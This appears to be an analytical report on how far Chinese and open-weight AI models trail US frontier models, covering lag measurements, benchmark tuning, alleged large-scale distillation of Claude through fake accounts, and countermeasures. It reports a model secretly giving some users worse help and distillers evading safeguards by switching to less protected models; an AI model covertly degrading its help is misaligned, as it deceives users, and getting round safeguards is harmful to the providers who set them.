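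This protection is weaker if the suppliers are likely to stop together. All five companies on that list answer to the Chinese government, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that its support for open models may not last. The suppliers may also all depend on the leaders. Lambert thinks open models keep up largely because their developers distil the best closed ones, though he expects this to matter less as RL becomes more important. If open models do rely on distillation, a leader that managed to block it could slow many suppliers at once. The House committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and recommended a national programme to build one with public computing power.

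## How far behind followers are: measurements of the lag

Estimates from 2026 put the best downloadable models anywhere from less than two months to ten months behind the leaders. Researchers compared different models and skills, and did not all define the lag the same way.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The *backward-looking gap* is the time since the leader reached the follower's current score. The *forward-looking gap* is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) notes that published lags are usually backward-looking, because anyone can look up past scores, while the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

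Suppose the leader is D points ahead on some index and has been gaining s_L points a year, while the follower gains s_F. If both progress in straight lines, then

backward-looking gap = D/s_L, and forward-looking gap = D/s_F.

The two are equal only if the leader and follower improve at the same rate. If the gap D is 8 points, and the leader gains 16 points a year while the follower gains 12, the follower is where the leader was 6 months ago but needs 8 months to reach the leader's current level.

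New releases also affect the two gaps differently. When a leader releases a much better model, the follower's backward-looking gap does not change, because the leader still passed the follower's score on the same date. The forward-looking gap jumps immediately. Anthropic's announcement of its powerful Mythos Preview model in April 2026 therefore left Chinese developers' backward-looking gap unchanged but greatly increased their forward-looking gap.

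Epoch AI's figures give different lags depending on how the lag is defined. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models scored on average 8 points below the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a follower improving at that rate would need 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months, to reach the leader's present score. Epoch AI, however, reports an average lag of four months.

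Most of the difference arises because Epoch defines catching up leniently. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it treats the open model as level if it wins in at least 5 per cent of them. If Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months, close to the 6.4 months calculated above.

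Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much uncertainty in scores can affect the measured lag. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. By best estimates, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty range for its score runs from 148 to 159, wide enough for it to count as level with some later and probably better models.

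### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in October 2025, was an average lag of three months since January 2023, equivalent to about 7 ECI points. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Two government bodies run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has focused on cyberattack skills, and in July 2026 it published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more fields. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

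An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the lag in a way that is easy to check. For each benchmark, it calculated the time between the first closed model passing a given score, such as 50 per cent, and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 lags.

| Date | Source | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | best open models since 2023 | ECI | 3 |
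| May 2026 | Epoch AI | best open models of 2026 | ECI | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| since 2023 | Epoch AI | best Chinese models | ECI | 7 (from 4 to 14) |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark analysis | best open models | 9 public | 4–6 |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark analysis | best open models | 8 private | 8–10 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 tests in five fields | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 9 tests in four fields | 6 |
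| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cyber version of ECI | 6–7 |

Epoch estimates a lag of seven months for China and three or four for open models. The difference comes partly from 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers were a long way behind and the best open models included Meta's Llama series, which is American. Those early years raise China's average. Since then the two comparisons have largely merged, because the best open models have mostly been Chinese. The analysis of 17 benchmarks gives basically the same result from July 2024 onwards whether it includes all open models or only Chinese ones.

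The lag also differs between skills, even within one field. UK AISI gave the models 70 narrow cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). But on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

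UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best cyber models even when it was new. UK AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such simulations than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

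The tests gave every model the same number of tokens, but followers would look better if every model had the same budget in dollars. One attempt at the simulated network used up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' list prices, that many tokens cost about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if failures are partly due to chance, but not if the model lacks a necessary skill.

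Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a large difference in ability.

### Public tests and unseen ones

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both used real scores, but they reached different estimates because they chose different tests.

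CAISI's calculation treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If model i has capability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results and rescales θ so that 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93 per cent of the time.

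The gap varied widely by field. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps secret, requires a model to rewrite a program in another language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the non-public questions of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

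These results fit the suspicion that followers tune their models to public tests. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that a developer can easily do this by building reinforcement learning environments that closely imitate a benchmark's tasks. The model then improves far more on the benchmark than on the work the benchmark stands for. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, where lags were nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. In an earlier example, the Yi model of the Chinese company 01.AI scored eight points lower on fresh data, according to the website gleech.

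Inflated self-reporting is a weaker explanation. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 scores announced by developers with independent results for the same models and found the announced scores about 5 percentage points higher on average. The difference in this gap between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant. If both sides exaggerate equally, the exaggeration roughly cancels out in a comparison, but the effect of choosing which tests to report does not cancel out in the same way.

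Private tests can also make followers look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run open models through other hosts, which sometimes set the models up badly. The leaders may also have had some exposure to private questions, since OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a supposedly private set of hard mathematics problems. The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai in its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

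CAISI guarded against some of these problems by choosing its tests before seeing the results, running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on a science test. But it is an agency of a government that wants American companies to win, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with a fairly steady gap on the Artificial Analysis index. At least CAISI's cyber figures have independent support, because UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

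CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, compared with eight months for V4 Pro, is weak evidence that China narrowed the gap between April and June. The later assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. PortBench was the only remaining secret capability test, and GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on it, no better than V4 Pro.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was then seven weeks old, GPT-5.6 Sol one week and Fable 5 five weeks.

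Several outside results supported Moonshot. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 also led a public ranking for web page design and matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea wrote that Kimi K3 showed that the recent success of Zhipu AI (Z.ai) was "not a one-off".

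scaling01 objected that Moonshot's 35 tests were a lopsided sample. Twelve concerned images and another twelve concerned agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. None covered cyber skills or very long texts, and there was hardly any serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tried Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Using these and other results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. American models had passed that level in February or March, which puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same method gives a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi K3 does best, make up 58 per cent of that index's weight.

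The projected gap was longer. scaling01 estimated a score of 161 for Mythos Preview and extended the Chinese trend line, which would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. The 90 per cent range is about 9 to 14 months. Both the score and the assumption of a straight line are uncertain. Moonshot's own trend is steeper and implies a gap of less than nine months.

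A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But in 41 attempts it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so in an average of 20 out of 41 attempts.

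On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The institutes had turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions would have refused many of these requests, so for an ordinary attacker the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models was smaller than these scores imply. According to The Decoder, the results also supported the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models.

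Kimi K3 was evidently close to the frontier in programming and agent work, several months behind in general ability and well behind in offensive cyber skills. It scored higher than Fable 5 on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. By mid-September Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

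### Unreleased models and tests that are too easy

Public comparisons include only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced and three and a half months before Fable 5 came out. A lag measured from a model's first internal use would therefore be longer than any in the table. Followers also take time to release a model after training it, but scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly for safety, which could add another month to the true gap.

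Delays between training and release are not new, however. Cloutier and colleagues point out that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, it released Fable 5 only 114 days later. All published lags are probably too short because they leave out unreleased models, but such models do little to explain why some of the lags shrank.

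Easy tests also make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap as a percentage of the leader's score on LiveBench, a collection of tests, and found that it fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 in May, 6 in June and 3 by October. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores behind the last figure, 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described that gap as the smallest on record.

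The ceiling effect that Fogelson and colleagues described may explain part of this narrowing, since DeepSeek's model still lost 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's. Converting a percentage gap into months also requires knowing how fast LiveBench scores have been rising. Lea warned that the narrowing does not mean Chinese companies will pass the American leaders.

A ceiling on an index's scores also affects forecasts. scaling01 extended trends for the same companies on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, which has a maximum of 100, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, which has no maximum, they were never projected to overtake them.

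### Does each new technique reopen the gap?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that a leader jumps ahead when it finds a new technique and keeps its advantage until others work out how to copy it, so a single trend line is the wrong way to look at the gap. They divide the history of language models into an era of scaling up, an era of reasoning that began with o1 in September 2024, and an era of agents that began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. For each era they chose tests that were difficult at the time and combined the results into a score relative to the era's best model.

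At the start of the scaling era, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. By December, DeepSeek's V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But by then OpenAI had been working for some time on making its GPT-4 models cheaper and faster, and its o1 model had already opened a new gap.

The revised R1 took 8.5 months to match o1, but in the agent era Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era, which would make it about 17 months in the first era.

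Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the last figure depends on which model is used as the starting point. On the team's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was better than Opus 4.5, and no open model passed GPT-5.2 for six months. Catching up with the first model of an era also does not mean reaching the frontier, because the leaders have released newer models by then. They released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Measured in these intervals, the catching-up time rose from about 2.2 to 2.9. Each release may be a smaller step than before, but it is hard to call this a clear gain for the followers.

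A cycle could still explain why measurements disagree even on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the cyber lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the general gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. The gap will tend to appear to widen when measured from just after a follower's success and to shrink when measured from just after a leader's breakthrough.

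### The position in late November 2026

By late November the gap had widened again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

Part of the 18-point gap comes from a change in the index. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. South Korea's Motif 3 also scored 47, in August, when it ranked only sixth among open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost certainly the better model, so the index has probably become harder.

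Tom's Hardware reported a projection that the lag could grow to nine months. The projection is based on Mozilla's estimate that open models were three to six months behind in September, and on the assumption that tighter limits on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers further. The article also cites Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a gap in intelligence, but that figure covers only cyber skills.

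A rough calculation suggests that nine months is near the top of the plausible range. The backward-looking gap grows by a month for every month in which the follower releases nothing better. If Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July and Moonshot had made no progress since, the lag would have reached nine or ten months by late November. Kimi K3.1 Pro is presumably somewhat better, so six to eight months seems more likely for general ability. Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed its next releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and the lag will keep growing until a better Chinese model appears.

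## Large-scale collection of leaders' outputs by rival firms

DeepSeek trained its six student models on about 800,000 examples generated by its own teacher model. American companies accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of secretly training on American models' outputs in the same way, on a far larger scale. If the accusations are true, some of the improvement in Chinese models' test scores came from training on the outputs of the American models they were trying to match.

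### The accusations

Soon after R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT's output, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). FDD is a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection against Chinese copying. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had already noticed people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

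In a letter of 12 February 2026 to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' answers automatically and had used intermediaries to hide the source of their requests, according to Reuters' account in The News.

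Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on the same day. According to TechInformed, it covers attempts to copy Google's Gemini, including one set of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the model's reasoning. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in April that xAI had made similar accusations.

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. It does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that three Chinese laboratories nevertheless held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's response.) Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The firms got access through resellers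 who ran large networks of accounts under false identities.

In June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 such accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the figures again and accused seven Chinese firms. The table lists the five firms for which Anthropic published counts. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that collection "between May and July" covered all 92 days.

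| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five counts add up to about 190 million, but they cover such different periods that the total means little. DeepSeek's daily rate was well above Moonshot's. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have taken about four hours to reach the total that Anthropic reported for it in February.

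Alibaba's 151 million probably includes most of the 28.8 million reported in June, because the earlier count ran from 22 April to 5 June. Even if the later count includes all the earlier exchanges, Alibaba would have had to average about 2.2 million a day for the rest of June and July, over three times its previous rate. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found traffic it had missed in June.

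### What the firms used Claude for

Alibaba mainly wanted example answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, saved the transcripts and used them to fine-tune the Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The tasks included software engineering, long agent tasks and writing kernels. DeepSeek had used the same method to train its student models, with one of its own models as the teacher.

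Other firms had Claude grade answers. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude to score answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is useful where no automatic check exists. DeepSeek had written of R1 that reliable rewards for writing were difficult to construct. A student model trained this way also learns from its own attempts, so the teacher's ability may limit it less, because judging an answer is often easier than writing a good one. Gudibande and colleagues had suggested this use of a leader's model in 2023.

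Claude also produced practice material for reinforcement learning (RL). Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it rebuild programmers' working environments from records of their sessions. Leaders mostly keep their RL environments secret, but a follower that can use a leader's model to help build new ones needs the originals less.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba's staff used Claude to help develop their training infrastructure and research model designs, and that SenseTime's staff used it to launch and monitor training runs. These uses are not distillation in any technical sense. Programmers everywhere use Claude for similar work, although Anthropic does not allow these firms to do so.

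According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, and says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Customers who thought they were using Kimi had sent passwords and internal code to an American company.

The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to the amount of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's may only have served customers. Long tasks inflate the count further. If a coding task takes 100 steps and each step counts as an exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges amount to about 1.5 million tasks. That would still be nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models.

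### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

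These are sensible grounds for an accusation, but only Anthropic has the full records. Resellers make attribution harder because they mix many customers' requests. Anthropic found that some accounts in a network used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic announced no lawsuits with its February accusations (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*), so the firms had no court in which to challenge the evidence. OpenAI's letter supports the charge against DeepSeek, but OpenAI has the same interests as Anthropic.

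The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers and training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to plan how AI agents should work together on programming problems, also to help train a smaller model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly, according to The Straits Times.

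The review shows that Chinese firms train on the output of American models and sometimes say so in print. It doesn't test Anthropic's counts, and people who publish their methods are unlikely to mention using fake accounts. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it found no government document telling companies to distil American models.

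*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP, takes its headline figures of over 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts from Anthropic's disclosures of February and June, so it is not a second independent source for these figures. SCSP states that these are allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

SCSP also warns against inferring the effects of distillation from a capabilities chart. By its figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 in November. Anthropic's largest counts of collection are from mid-2026, after the period these figures cover. Earlier collection from OpenAI might have helped to narrow the gap, but the chart can't separate its effect from that of Chinese firms' own engineering.

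Another kind of evidence is that Chinese models write measurably like American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times. This can happen even if a firm never collected outputs directly from those models. American models' answers are common on the web, and DeepSeek says that V3-Base picked up many of them from ordinary pages. Developers can also use public collections of conversations such as ShareGPT, or distil a third company's model that learned from Claude.

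Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of secretly distilled models sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 60 per cent of models trained only on recent web pages do too. Seeing a model do this would then multiply the odds of secret distillation by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Even odds would become a probability of 60 per cent, which is far from proof. Nobody knows the real percentages. A similar style also doesn't mean similar ability. The imitation models of 2023 picked up ChatGPT's use of lists but not its knowledge.

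If Anthropic is right about the forwarded requests, a "Kimi" that calls itself Claude may be Claude. Anyone who studies how closely models resemble each other, or measures a follower's lag, should therefore run the downloaded weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, rather than rely on the company's own service.

### The replies

The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's letter, Alibaba did not comment on Reuters' review, and Zhipu did not immediately respond when Anthropic named it again in October. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the collection might amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official cited by The Straits Times, the Chinese side replied that distillation was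 a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

Distillation is a standard method. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small model on labels produced by a larger one. In October 2024 OpenAI published instructions for distilling its best models through its API. Anthropic also calls the method legitimate, but objects to how these firms got the material. A developer can distil its own model, or someone else's with permission, without deceiving anyone, whereas Anthropic says the networks behind the Chinese campaigns used false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen login details.

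Critics answered that American companies had also gathered their training data without permission. After the February disclosure, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", Just Security reports. The previous September, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries, in a settlement covering about 500,000 works. Anthropic defended itself on X, saying that distillation is legitimate when it follows the licensing rules, but this did not satisfy its critics, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

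Just Security argues that the two cases differ because the Chinese firms used tens of thousands of fake accounts and because the Chinese military may end up using their models. It adds that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. This last difference is the clearest, since book authors sued and won a settlement, while Anthropic would have great trouble collecting damages in China. The fake accounts are a weaker contrast, because pirate libraries are not an honest source of books either.

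The accusers also have money at stake. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects Anthropic's appeal for government help with its planned sale of shares, since investors will want to know whether cheaper rivals can copy its product. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. If Chinese progress depends on American models, it said, that progress doesn't prove that the controls have failed. The argument is reasonable, but it gives Anthropic a motive to find distillation important.

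The firms probably did collect Claude's output on a large scale, as Anthropic alleges. Anthropic has a motive to exaggerate, but that does not show it invented the accusation, and the details it has given would be risky to make up. How much the firms gained is far less certain. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

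### Hiding the reasoning and blocking the accounts

Leaders can make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Techzine reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer display the full reasoning and show customers at most a summary. A follower can still collect the answers, but not the worked steps that DeepSeek and the s1 team used to train their student models so efficiently. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how a model reached its conclusion.

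Such collection is hard to detect because a single request usually looks harmless. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, made through about 25,000 accounts, averaged about 26 per account per day, which is normal for a programmer. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill, and tries to trace the whole network to the organisation behind it. It shares its findings with other laboratories and cloud providers.

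Anthropic went further when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Besides visible defences against distillation, the model had hidden ones that made it less useful for developing rival models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (quoted in Willison 2026). Users who triggered them would have received worse help without knowing it. Anthropic soon apologised and called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison 2026). It explained that users can probe visible safeguards, which must therefore be stronger and take longer to build.

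In October Anthropic said that new measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts to the system. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent offenders. It also charges for the requests it blocks. It says the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent.

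Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the fall, and the estimate can miss extraction that goes undetected. It also covers only reasoning, not finished answers or grading. Even a true fall of 99 per cent might leave a follower with plenty of material. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, and Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model considerably with a thousand well-chosen examples. But a follower close to the frontier probably needs many difficult examples from the newest models, so the loss could be serious.

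The measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. A company that cared only about publicity would be unlikely to accept such a loss, though Anthropic may expect to earn the money back if cheap imitations become rarer.

Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. One company's defences may therefore do little unless its competitors adopt similar ones. Anthropic has also said that its new measures may not work for long. ByteDance, meanwhile, has chosen to stop distilling rivals' models.

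### Threats of sanctions

The US government took up the companies' complaints in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign actors, chiefly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He warned in a memo that they could sell products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List "will be on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on that list.

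In June, Osmonbekov wrote that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets. Prosecutors might have more success charging unauthorised access, because the firms used false credentials, but they could rarely bring a defendant in China to court.

Just Security proposes penalties that escalate in three steps. The US government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and finally bar them from dealing with American businesses. At each step it would name the conditions for lifting the penalties. Just Security argues that blocking accounts does a distiller almost no harm, whereas sanctions would threaten its business. China could retaliate by restricting exports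 of critical minerals, as it has done before.

Zhipu's record raises doubts about the first step. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic accuses it of collecting Claude's outputs a year and a half later. Zhipu is an imperfect test, because the department listed it for helping to modernise China's military, and ending distillation might not have got it removed. Still, a firm that already has trouble buying American chips may have more reason to copy American models and less to lose by doing so. In November, Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation, and the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's threat.

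## Access to the leaders' chips, data and researchers

A follower can also try to get the inputs the leaders use to make their models. For Chinese developers, chips are the hardest to get, because the US restricts chip exports. Data and researchers move between companies and countries more easily.

### How much less compute Chinese developers have

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, this estimate includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses the same number to compare the two countries, but the estimate covers only laboratories.

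A 16-fold gap in AI compute between the US and China looks too large for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China by then made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. China therefore had about 9 per cent of the world total. Even if the US had owned all the rest, its advantage would have been only about tenfold. A 16-fold gap is more plausible at a later date, or between the two countries' leading laboratories if the American ones get a larger share of their country's chips than the Chinese ones do.

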